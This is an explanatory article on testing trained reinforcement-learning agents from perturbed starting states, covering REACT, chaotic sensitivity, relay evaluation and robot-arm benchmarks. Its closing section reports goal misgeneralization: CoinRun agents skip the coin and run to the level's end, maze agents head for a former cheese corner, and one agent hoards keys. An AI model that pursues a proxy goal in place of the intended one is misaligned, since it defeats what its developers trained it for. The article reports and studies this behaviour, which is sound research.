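# Perturbing the starting state of a trained reinforcement-learning agent to show how it behaves

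## What the method does and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Training produces a policy, the rule that determines the agent's action in each situation. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell how it will behave by inspecting its weights, so people run it and watch. Perturbing the starting state is a way of choosing which runs to watch. An analyst keeps the policy fixed, starts each episode (one run of the task) from a different state, and collects a small set of contrasting runs from which a person can work out how the policy behaves.

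### An agent trained from one corner

Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2024) developed REACT, short for Revealing Evolutionary Action Consequence Trajectories, at LMU Munich. In *REACT*, they trained an agent on a small, flat board of 11 by 11 cells. The outer ring is wall, which leaves 81 cells where the agent can stand. The agent can move up, down, left or right, according to Ecosyste.ms' *hyphi-gym* page, which documents the team's package of test environments. Each step subtracts one point, reaching the target adds 50, and the episode ends at the target or after 100 steps.

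During training, the agent always started in the same corner. The researchers deliberately stopped training after 35,000 steps, when the agent had only just begun to reach the target reliably. From that corner, it now reaches the target in 16 moves and scores 34 points. Sixteen is the fewest moves possible between opposite corners of a nine-by-nine board, so this run alone shows no fault in the agent's behavior.

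But a run of 16 moves touches at most 17 cells. In the other 64, nobody has seen the agent act. It may walk straight to the target from all of them. It may also circle or stand still until time runs out, at a cost of 100 points, and the run from the corner gives no way to tell. (From some cells, it turns out, the agent does fail.)

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a teaching guide, lists its five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, a reward function, a rule for how one state leads to the next, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, while an observation may leave things out. The agent on the flat board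 observes the full state, but a robot with a camera rarely does.

The distribution of starting states matters most here. It gives the probability of each state at step 0, and it can be wide or put all its weight on a single state. Altmann and colleagues deliberately use one distribution for training and another for inspection. In the grid worlds, they train from one fixed start and then examine the policy from many. They know that more varied training would probably produce a policy that copes better with new situations, but they chose narrow training so that they would have a possibly inadequate policy to expose. This is a fair way to demonstrate a tool, though it also selects the case in which changing the start can reveal the most.

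A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and then draws one at random. On the board, a stochastic policy might give "right" a probability of 0.9 and share the rest among the other three moves. For a robot arm, the actions are continuous quantities such as forces. The policy then typically gives the centre and width of a bell curve from which the program draws the action, so the "probability" of an action is strictly a density.

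Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. The return is the sum of those rewards, 34 in the run from the corner. (Training algorithms often count later rewards for less, by a discount factor.) If $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, the probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a particular trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps is

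$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The factor $\rho_0(s_0)$ is the probability that an episode starts in state $s_0$. For each step, the product multiplies the probability that the policy picks the action taken by the probability that the environment responds as it did. Perturbing the starting state replaces $\rho_0$ and leaves the policy and the environment's dynamics unchanged, so any difference between two runs must come from the starting state or from chance.

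The REACT experiments use two training algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trained the grid-world agents, improves the policy using its own recent trajectories and limits how much each update can change it. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which trained the policies for a simulated robot arm, learns to estimate the return from each action and adds a bonus for randomness in choosing actions.

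Both algorithms raise the return from the starts they train on, but competence from other starts may not improve and can fall. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures this on Minigrid and BabyAI, two collections of grid tasks with several rooms. The experimenters moved the agent into other rooms, with ten random starts in each and the task still solvable from all of them, and gave it one attempt per start. A policy trained further with PPO succeeded in 21.1% of attempts at the "Goto" tasks and 12.5% at "Pickup", compared with 30.2% and 15.2% for the pretrained policy. The drop is small on "Pickup" but substantial on "Goto". An analyst can learn from these figures how often the agent fails in the new rooms, but has to look at the trajectories to learn what it does there.

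### Inherent behaviour, and how the method tries to show it

Altmann and colleagues want to reveal a policy's "inherent behavior", as opposed to the optimal behaviour that developers usually check. They don't define the phrase formally, but as they use it, it covers what the policy does across the states it could be put in, whether or not it earns reward there. This includes a run in which the agent walks to a wall and stays there, as well as the perfect run from the corner. They therefore leave reward out of the score REACT uses to select trajectories, and use it only afterwards to check whether the selected trajectories differ.

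The idea is older than REACT. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) describes an agent that always starts in the top-left room during training. A well-trained agent may take nearly the same path to the goal every time, so no recording from training shows the top-right room, where the agent will have to work later. One remedy is to change the starting states by hand. The paper instead proposes having a second policy move the agent to a new state and then return control to the original policy. This guarantees that the agent can reach the new state, which might not be true of a state picked by hand.

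REACT is applied to agents after training. It works with any type of network and treats the policy as a black box, except that the analyst must be able to read the probability the policy gave to each action. REACT explains the whole policy, unlike other work on altered states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers methods that explain a single decision. For instance, Olson and colleagues trained a generator that takes a frame from an Atari game and produces a similar frame in which the agent would act differently. Their explanation is the altered frame, whereas REACT only starts the run from an altered state, and the person learns from what the agent does next.

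In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add random disturbances to the agent's actions during the episode, rather than changing its starting state. They record the effect on total reward and fit a simplified causal model to the results. They tried this on pendulum control and robot table tennis, among other tasks. Their method gives a compact account of what raises or lowers reward, whereas REACT produces recordings that viewers have to summarise themselves.

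Changing the starting state is easy to confuse with adversarial attacks and with retraining on more varied starts. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most adversarial attacks on agents distort the agent's observations within a small numerical bound and need real-time access to the agent. A changed start instead alters the actual situation once, before the first action, with no further intervention during the episode. Retraining produces a new policy, which may well be better, but the analyst wants to understand the existing one.

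Other work uses demonstrations to teach. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes lessons in which people watch a robot's policy at work in examples of rising difficulty, take tests along the way, and see more examples when they answer wrongly. REACT does not arrange its demonstrations into lessons or test the people who watch them. Altmann and colleagues did not measure how much their demonstrations help a human observer, reasoning that usefulness depends on the task and they wanted a method for any task. That limit is defensible, but it leaves the 2024 paper's central promise, that people will understand the policy better, as an assumption.

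### The procedure in five steps

The method comes down to a short routine, given here with REACT's choices as the example.

1. Choose the variables. Decide which parts of the starting state may change, and within what limits. In the grid worlds REACT changes only the agent's position. For the robot arm it changes the position of the gripper and that of the target.
2. Generate starts. Draw a first batch at random and throw out any from which no episode can begin.
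3. Run the policy. Start the frozen policy from each of these states and record the complete trajectory.
4. Score the trajectories. REACT's joint fitness favours a trajectory that differs from the others in the set, both in its route and in how widely it ranges and how certain the policy was of its actions. An evolutionary search then recombines and mutates the starting states, runs the policy again from the new ones, and keeps the best.
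5. Show the result. Give a person the trajectories that remain, as plotted paths, a map of the cells they visit, or video.

The flat board has only 81 possible starts, so a computer can run them all, and the search in step 4 seems unnecessary. The method still needs a score to choose which runs to show, because Altmann and colleagues keep the demonstration set small to avoid tiring viewers. After preliminary trials, they settled on ten trajectories for the grid worlds.

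Listing every starting state becomes harder when more variables can change. If the target can also occupy any free cell, the same board has 81 × 80, or 6,480, starting states. The robot arm's starting state has six continuous coordinates, three for the gripper and three for the target, so listing every combination is impossible. In 2024 the team used 30 trajectories for the arm and ran the search for 1,000 rounds, compared with 40 on the flat board. They expected random sampling to perform poorly in larger spaces like these, but they hadn't tested this in the grid worlds, where they varied only the agent's position.

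### The publications behind REACT

The Munich team published the first REACT preprint in April 2024. In it they compare sets of demonstrations mainly through box plots of return and trajectory length, and take a wide spread as a sign of varied behaviour. The conference paper followed the same year at ECTA, part of the 16th International Joint Conference on Computational Intelligence. Its abstract includes a claim of "up to 400% increased fidelities" that is not in the preprint's abstract. Altmann and colleagues compute the fidelity score from the spread of returns, so it does not measure how well people understood anything.

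An extended preprint appeared on 20 April 2025 under a new title, *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025). It compares REACT with random starts and with versions of the method that lack some of its parts, and it examines how sensitive the search is to its settings. It also changes the policies and settings in the robot-arm experiment, so the 2024 and 2025 figures for the arm come from different tests.

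Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2026) published the journal version under the same title in *SN Computer Science* in April 2026. Its abstract contains the same findings as the preprint's and differs only in small points of wording, such as "provides" for "offers".

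## Why a different starting state changes what a fixed policy does

A frozen policy is only half of what produces a trajectory. The environment's response to each action becomes the policy's next input. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, treat the two halves as one closed loop. If neither involves chance, a single rule describes it:

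$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t, \pi(s_t)\big).$$

Here $\pi(s_t)$ is the policy's action and $f$ is the environment's response. Applying the rule to $s_0$ gives $s_1$, applying it again gives $s_2$, and so on until the episode ends. The rule has no other inputs, so the starting state determines the whole run. If the policy or the environment involves chance, an analyst has to run each start several times before attributing a difference between runs to the start.

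Much of the difference between runs comes from the agent responding correctly to where it starts, so a new path is not by itself a sign of a fault. For example, an agent that starts to the right of its target has to go left. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* reports that in the BabyAI room tests, a successful run from a new start often needed a substantially different strategy from the original one.

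A changed start can also change the agent's trajectory in three less obvious ways, all of which can occur in one run. A tiny difference between two starts can grow, the new start can fall on the other side of a threshold, or the agent can reach states it never encountered in training.

### Small differences that grow

Take two runs from almost the same start and call the distance between their states $d_t$ at step $t$. If the closed loop pulls neighbouring states together, the distance shrinks. If it pushes them apart, each step multiplies the distance by roughly the same factor, as interest does with a debt. The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures the rate:

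$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{d_0\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{d_t}{d_0}.$$

The inner limit keeps the two runs close enough for the measurement to be local, and the outer one averages over a long time. The exponent is "maximal" because a gap may grow in some directions and shrink in others, and the fastest growth soon dominates. While the gap is small, it follows the law

$$d_t \approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

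Suppose two starts differ by 0.0001 and the gap grows as $e^{\lambda t}$, with $\lambda = 0.05$ per step. The gap reaches size 1 when $e^{0.05t} = 10{,}000$, which gives $t = 9.21/0.05$, or about 184 steps. Matching the starts ten times more precisely would delay this by only 46 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives $1/\lambda$, known as the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which prediction becomes effectively meaningless. Here that would be 20 steps, which is too short for so small a gap, because the gap grows less than threefold in that time.

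The difference between two runs eventually stops growing, because a robot's joints have limits and a walking robot keeps returning to similar postures. The runs end up about as different as two unrelated moments of the same walk. Mathematicians call such a system chaotic, meaning that neighbouring states separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for chaos in policies trained on seven simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The easier tasks involve moving a point mass or keeping a pole upright on a cart. In the harder ones, a two-legged walker stands, walks or runs, or a cheetah-like body runs. For each task they trained three policies with each of three algorithms: SAC, the comparable TD3, and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy inside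 it. From each of 20 starting states, they displaced each state variable in turn by 0.0001 and tracked the gaps between the displaced and original trajectories over 1,000 steps. They shrank the gaps again every ten steps, because the growth rate can't be measured once a gap is large. They also tested a controller that does nothing.

Without any actions, the exponent was zero in every task, so the trained policies caused any growth or shrinkage of perturbations. In the point-mass and cart-pole tasks, SAC and TD3 gave negative exponents, meaning that small perturbations die out. Young and Pugeault connect this with the rewards, which these tasks give for holding the system in one place. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even in these tasks, with exponents between 0.015 and 0.033. In the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaos. Dreamer V3's exponent for walking was 0.16, and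 at that rate a gap of 0.0001 grows to 1 in 57 steps.

One example is a walker under a SAC policy, in a simulator with no randomness. When the initial angle of its torso was changed by 0.0005 degrees in either direction, the runs had diverged after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed considerably.

Different motion does not always mean a different score. Dreamer V3 scored 979 out of a possible 1,000 on pole balancing even though its motion never settled down. But in the walking and running tasks, the rewards became erratic. When Young and Pugeault gradually varied the size of a single perturbation, the total reward rose and fell, and some starts did badly under a policy that did well on average. This makes it hard to choose demonstrations, because two starts that look identical on video can give a good run and a bad one, and no visible feature of the start explains the difference.

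In *GIFT*, the same researchers (Young and Pugeault, 2026) offer a reason for the chaos. The reward for a walking humanoid depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so everything else can drift without lowering it. To test this, they recorded 128 runs of a trained policy, picked the one with the highest reward, and trained the policy further to match that run in every variable the policy observes. The SAC humanoid's exponent for walking fell from 0.19 to 0.003, and its reward rose slightly. By the growth law, a gap of 0.0001 would grow to size 1 in 48 steps before the extra training and in about 2,700 steps after it, far longer than the 1,000-step episode.

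Young and Pugeault report roughly tenfold reductions for both SAC and PPO, but their figures support this only for SAC. The PPO walker became slightly more chaotic when walking. PPO hardly learned the humanoid tasks (it scored 28 points out of 1,000 for walking), so its low exponents there are not evidence about a competent policy.

Not every complex policy behaves chaotically. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied policies with an internal memory that carries over from step to step. The state of the closed loop then includes both the memory and the environment, so the same physical start can lead to different runs if the memory differs. They trained policies on mazes and video games, using two quite different training methods and several kinds of network. The trained policies settled into repeating cycles and soon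 returned to them after a nudge to the environment or the memory. Their exponents, measured over 1,000 steps, were mostly negative, while those of untrained networks were positive. However, Li and colleagues took these measurements after the agent had adapted to its task over several episodes, so the results show that a settled routine is stable, but not that the first run from an unfamiliar start would be.

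### Thresholds

The growth law assumes that a start can change by an arbitrarily small amount. On REACT's flat board the smallest change is one cell, so the exponent defined above has no meaning there. Neighbouring starts can still lead to very different runs, because a single step can separate them.

Sometimes the threshold lies in the policy. Suppose a network scores "right" at 5.1 and "up" at 5.0 in one cell, and the reverse in the next. If the agent always takes the higher-scoring action, it passes a wall on one side from the first cell and on the other side from the second, so a small change in the scores produces a very different route. A stochastic policy might instead go right 52% of the time from one cell and 48% from the other, and a single run from each would not reveal the difference.

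The threshold can also lie in the environment. In a grid world, the same step up is harmless in one column and drops the agent into a hole in the next. Contact creates a similar threshold for robots. A gripper that closes a millimetre short of the right position pushes the object away instead of lifting it.

Nasir and Zenati draw maps of such dividing lines. They run the policy for $T$ steps from every cell of a grid and compare each end point with the end points of neighbouring starts. The comparison gives a matrix $J$, whose columns hold the change in the end point for a one-cell change of start in each direction. From it they compute a finite-time Lyapunov exponent for each start:

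$$\sigma(s_0) = \frac{1}{T}\ln \lVert J\rVert,$$

where $\lVert J\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $J$ stretches any displacement. If moving the start one cell to the right moves the end point by ten cells after 20 steps, and moving it up changes nothing, then $\sigma$ is $\ln(10)/20$, or about 0.115. Where all the neighbouring runs end at the target, there is no stretching at all.

High values form ridges on the map, and starts on opposite sides of a ridge lead to different places. In a grid with a simple wall, a ridge developed along the wall during training. A ridge means that neighbouring runs diverge there, which could happen because one of them gets stuck. Nasir and Zenati's interpretation of ridges around obstacles as learned safety barriers therefore seems too generous.

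The second kind of map is more directly useful for finding failures. Researchers start many runs at random positions, count where the runs end, and look for clusters outside the goal. They then restart the agent from each cluster to find out whether it is a trap or a place that runs pass through. In a grid with a U-shaped obstacle, the combined weight of the clusters outside the goal was 1.23 times that of the densest spot at the goal. Most restarted runs got out, and weighting each cluster by the share of runs that stayed stuck reduced the ratio to 0.07.

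The same test found no traps in ready-made policies for two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and rocking a car out of a valley. A ready-made policy for a third task, landing a small spacecraft, did much worse. The clusters away from the landing pad had 3.9 times the weight of the one at the pad, and no run restarted from those clusters reached the pad.

Nasir and Zenati call the landing policy demonstrably unsafe, based on a map of how it behaves when the craft starts upright and motionless at each position. A craft in a normal descent is seldom motionless, and the map does not show how often these starting states would occur in use.

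They also derive a guarantee from the map, but it is extremely conservative. For the pendulum, two runs are guaranteed to be within 0.05 of each other after 20 steps if their starts differ by less than 0.00000003. This threshold is so small because the calculation assumes the worst stretching found anywhere in the region. In their simulations, runs from all over the map converged on the upright position. Running this policy from many starts shows far more about how it behaves than the guarantee does.

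### States the policy never met in training

A neural network produces an output for any input of the right size, but training adjusts that output only in the states the agent visits. In other states, the network extrapolates without correction. PPO can make this worse because it learns from recent runs, which may cover a narrower range of states as the policy improves and becomes more repetitive.

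A fair test can't use just any random state, because every policy may fail from it. A humanoid already halfway to the floor, for example, will fall whichever policy controls it. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) addresses this by defining controllable states, which lie on a high-return trajectory with at least a set number of steps remaining. Some agent has done well from each of these states, so if another agent fails there, the failure is due to that agent and not the state.

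Lan and colleagues call their test relay evaluation. One trained agent runs for a while, then a second, independently trained agent takes over the same body mid-run. The second agent fails if the simulator ends the episode early, typically because the robot has fallen. The researchers trained 160 agents, ten for each of four types of algorithm on each of four simulated bodies. They recorded 200 runs of each agent, kept the 100 with the highest returns, and drew five states from each of those runs for the other agents to continue from.

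PPO agents controlling the humanoid failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary testing, but 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The failure rate for SAC agents rose from 0.9% to 38.0%. On the four-legged "Ant", PPO's failure rate rose only from 1.0% to 3.5%, so an unfamiliar state evidently matters less when the body is hard to knock over.

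These perturbations are large, because the new agent takes over in the middle of a stride with another agent's posture and speed. Chaos, meaning sensitivity to tiny differences, therefore does not explain the failures. Lan and colleagues also tested PPO variants designed to withstand small distortions in the agent's observations, but this robustness did not make them reliable when they started from another agent's state. On the two-legged walker, they failed 76% of the time when they took over from other agents of the same kind.

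Each SAC humanoid agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a fixed pose, and the poses differed from agent to agent. An agent that takes over from another has to move the body into its own pose without toppling it, which may explain the failures. A two-dimensional plot of the states that six humanoid agents visited showed almost no overlap between them. Plots of this kind can exaggerate gaps, so the failures are better evidence that the agents visit different states.

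The networks' return estimates partly reflected the risk of failure. In humanoid states taken from other SAC agents, a SAC agent's estimate of its future return averaged 103 where it went on to fail and 305 where it succeeded, compared with 590 in its own states. The ranges are wide, so a low estimate is only a warning that the agent may fail.

A policy can extrapolate without behaving erratically. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) describes racing drones trained with PPO on a single track. These agents appear to find one high-scoring sequence of states and actions and stick to it. In one crash on an unfamiliar track, the drone turned right because the first turn of its training track had been to the right. A new track is a bigger change than a new starting position, but the mechanism is the same. The agent repeats its trained behaviour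 in a different situation, so the result changes.

### Robot arms in changed poses

The most extensive recent tests are of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Most of these models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, so the tests are only indirect evidence about the agents described so far. The models are also much larger than those agents and closer to what laboratories now put on real robots.

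Many developers test robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticize LIBERO for reusing its training tasks as test tasks, with the objects moved too slightly for a viewer to see. When they moved the objects further, the success of two models, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero beyond 0.2 of the simulator's units of length. The newer π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. The arm went to where the object had been in training. When they removed the object, the arm still went there and closed its gripper.

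In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the arm as well as the objects. They altered its initial joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5 in the simulator's units and kept the task the same. All ten models they tested did far worse. Success fell from 94.2% to 6.6% for π0 and from 95.2% to 50.3% for UniVLA, the least affected model. RIPT-VLA, which had additional training by reinforcement learning, fell from 97.5% to 36.7%, almost the same drop as OpenVLA-OFT, which was trained by imitation alone.

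Part of the difficulty may come from how these models express movement. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) explains that many of them give each action in coordinates fixed to the room, so the same intended movement, such as reaching for a handle, takes quite different numbers from a different initial pose. A model that instead chose a local frame of reference from its observations succeeded in 66.0% of the tests with a changed pose.

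Newer models have narrowed the gap, though unevenly. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports on a model that succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO trials. It managed 60.77% when the arm started in a different pose, compared with 94.92% under changed lighting. The lighting changes may simply have been milder, as *RoboSeed* itself warns. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a model that learns to predict video of the robot's next few moments, with extra weight on the parts of the scene that the robot's actions affect. It compares that model with others on LIBERO-Plus and on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a benchmark for two-armed robots. These are some of its success rates, in per cent:

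| Model | LIBERO-Plus, usual pose | LIBERO-Plus, changed pose | RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, usual pose | RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, changed pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 77.5 | 78.4 | 27.6 |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 89.7 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 44.5 | 91.2 | 53.2 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 96.2 | 92.2 | 81.4 |

In LIBERO-Plus, the four models score almost the same when the robot starts in its usual pose, but their scores differ by more than 50 points when that pose is changed. X-VLA scores lowest of the four when the two-armed robot starts in its usual pose, but changing the pose barely lowers its score. A high score from the training start is evidently a poor predictor of performance from other starts.

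The exact figures warrant some caution, because details of the set-up can apparently matter as much as the choice of model. *ΔWAM* lists the older π0 twice for changed poses on LIBERO-Plus, at 6.0% and, in a rerun, at 40.8%.

### Training from many starts

If agents fail because states are unfamiliar, training them from such states should help. Lan and colleagues tried this in two ways. They first let agents begin some training episodes from states that other agents had visited, and the new agent did better in the relay test when they drew on more of these other agents. Training the extra agents takes a lot of computation, so they then restarted each agent from states in its own old runs, chosen partly using its estimates of future return. These runs contain states the agent no longer visits, because its behaviour changes during training. The second method cut the failure rate of SAC agents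 in the relay test to less than a third in most settings, with no loss in ordinary testing.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) took the idea much further in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, using PPO to train simulated robot arms on tasks such as inserting a peg or screwing a leg into a table. An episode could begin with the arm away from the object, close to it or holding it in mid-air, or with the object almost in its final place. They generated these starts automatically, threw out physically impossible ones, and drew from the rest at random throughout training. With each task's full range of starting positions, the arm succeeded about 95% of the time with the peg, 94% with the table leg and 90% with a drawer.

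To test how much the starting state still mattered, Yin and colleagues took one from a successful demonstration and disturbed it with forces of increasing strength. Three comparison methods, each given 100 demonstrations, succeeded much less often under small disturbances, while the policy trained from varied starts was barely affected by large ones. For the table leg, they also tried 1,000 different initial positions. Their policy succeeded across the whole workspace, but the best comparison method succeeded only in scattered areas, even though it had trained on the same range.

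Some of the benefit disappeared when the robot had to rely on cameras. The original policies receive the exact positions of all objects. Yin and colleagues trained camera-based copies on 80,000 runs of those policies, and in simulation the copy for the peg task succeeded only 55% of the time. Even if a policy has learned which actions work from a given start, it can fail when it cannot identify its current state.

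More training data may do little to help a policy handle changed starting states. When Fei and colleagues gave one imitation-trained model more than 20,000 additional demonstrations from varied scenes, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under changed camera angles, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changed initial poses. A more general agent can also be slower. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* describes a drone agent that could handle many tracks and completed about 70% of its attempts on unfamiliar ones, but was 14.5% slower than specialists on the tracks they had trained on.

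An analyst who perturbs the start of a broadly trained policy should therefore expect fewer failures, at least within the range of starts it trained on. The REACT team saw a mild version of this in their robot-arm task, FetchReach, where a fully trained policy's returns hardly varied with the start. How such a policy succeeds may still be informative. For example, the arm that Yin and colleagues trained on the drawer task never learned to grasp the drawer firmly. Instead, it flips the drawer over, repeatedly if necessary, and then pushes it into the cabinet.

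## Why unusual starting states can tell an observer more

An observer learns something from a new starting state when they have more than one plausible description of the policy in mind and the descriptions imply different behavior from that state. Otherwise they may learn nothing, even though the trajectory is usually new. Such differences are rare at the training start, because every plausible description has to fit the same successful run.

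### The argument in numbers

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and pits. Suppose the coin was always at the right end during training, and an observer who has watched the trained agent thinks "it goes to the coin" and "it goes right" are equally likely descriptions of its behavior. Both predict the same path from the training start, so watching another run from there would not help the observer choose between them.

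Now the observer moves the coin before the episode begins. An agent that goes to the coin reaches it with probability 0.95, say, since it may still fall into a pit. An agent that goes right reaches it only by accident, with probability 0.05. If the agent does reach the coin, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{to the coin} \mid \text{reached})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{reached})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \frac{95}{5}.$$

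One run has moved the observer from even odds to 95:5. If the agent had missed the coin, the odds would have moved to 5:95.

The observer can also work out in advance how much a start is likely to teach, measured in bits. One bit is the gain from learning the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If the two descriptions give the outcome probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected gain is

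$$I = h\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(h(p)+h(q)\big),\qquad h(x) = -x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x).$$

The function $h$ measures how uncertain an outcome is. With $p=0.95$ and $q=0.05$, the gain is $1-0.286$, or about 0.71 bits. At the training start, $p=q$, so the gain is zero.

The 0.05 is optimistic if the coin is placed at random. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a crude program that only moves or jumps to the right, and it picked up 55.50% of randomly placed coins. With 0.555 in place of 0.05, the expected gain drops to about 0.17 bits. A success now moves the odds only to 1.7:1, and it would take six in a row to pass the 19:1 that a single success gave before. A miss is still strong evidence, at about 9:1 in favour of "it goes right". The observer would do better to put the coin somewhere that an agent heading right would not pass.

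Watching an agent's run can also be more informative than reading its score. The trained agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested got the coin in 59.13% of levels, which is so close to the crude program's result that the score alone reveals little about how the agent behaves. In one recording, the agent repeatedly jumps against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

More footage of an agent in its usual conditions may not help an observer predict what it will do in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how both work in its original patients. New patients take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper constructs two internal models that fit every observation of the original patients equally well but lead to different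 treatment choices for the new ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system could believe that one treatment is better by as much as 0.4, or that the other is better by as much as 0.8.

They also prove when an observer can rule out a decision in the new conditions. Ruling one out is more likely if those conditions were common in the original data, so ordinary runs are least useful for predicting behaviour from unusual starts. The proof assumes that the system makes the best decision by its own standards. A half-trained agent like REACT's may not do this, so the observer can infer less about what it will do.

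### What moving the coin showed

The CoinRun example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the training reward was for.

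Moving the coin could not show whether the agent was simply going right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 runs that reached it. This changes the rules of the environment rather than the starting state, but the reasoning is the same, since it tests the agent in a situation where the remaining descriptions predict different behavior. The part of the network that estimates future return gave its highest values just before the wall, so an observer who relied on those estimates would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

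Agents trained in mazes behaved similarly. A mouse trained with its cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, leaving out those where the red line lay in its way. In a third task, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

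An analyst can distinguish between different descriptions of an agent depending on which variable they change. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with scripted trajectories on a 20-by-20 grid. Moving the agent exposes a policy that has memorized a single route, because it wanders at random until it crosses that route. Moving the goal exposes a policy that heads for the goal's old location. They used a statistical test to estimate the probability that a goal-directed agent had produced each trajectory. It was over 99.9% for the policy that headed for the old location and under 7% for the one that had memorized a route.

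In REACT's grid worlds, only the agent's position changes between starting states. "It goes to the target" and "it goes to that corner" therefore predict the same trajectory from each of the 81 cells of the flat board. An observer can't tell which explanation is right from runs that begin in those cells, however varied the runs are.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put the distinction into a definition. A level $\theta$, meaning one complete arrangement of the maze and the objects in it, is non-distinguishing for a true goal $R$ and a proxy goal $\tilde R$ if

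$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the goal in the superscript. In words, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A level with the cheese in its usual corner is non-distinguishing. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, because there a mouse that heads for the corner does badly.

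Including a few distinguishing levels in training often doesn't remove the problem. If such levels make up 1% of training, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere gives up at most 1% of the highest possible return, and training may never correct so small a loss. In two of the three grid tasks that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had largely fixed the problem in their CoinRun agent with 2%, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The threshold evidently depends on the task, so the analyst has to test the policy even when its training included some variety.

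### When the right description is missing

The coin calculation assumes that one of the observer's descriptions is true. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found a case where neither was true. They took one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse agents, trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five region at the top right, and ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. An observer who had seen one such run and applied the 95:5 odds would have been confident in a description that was wrong for more than a quarter of the mazes.

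Mini and colleagues predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time from three distances in the maze, so the choice was not random. Even after they allowed for the number of steps to the cheese, the agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, including when a wall was in between. "It goes to the cheese if the cheese is near, and otherwise often to the corner" is a better description than either of the original ones, and an observer needs to see many starts to arrive at it.

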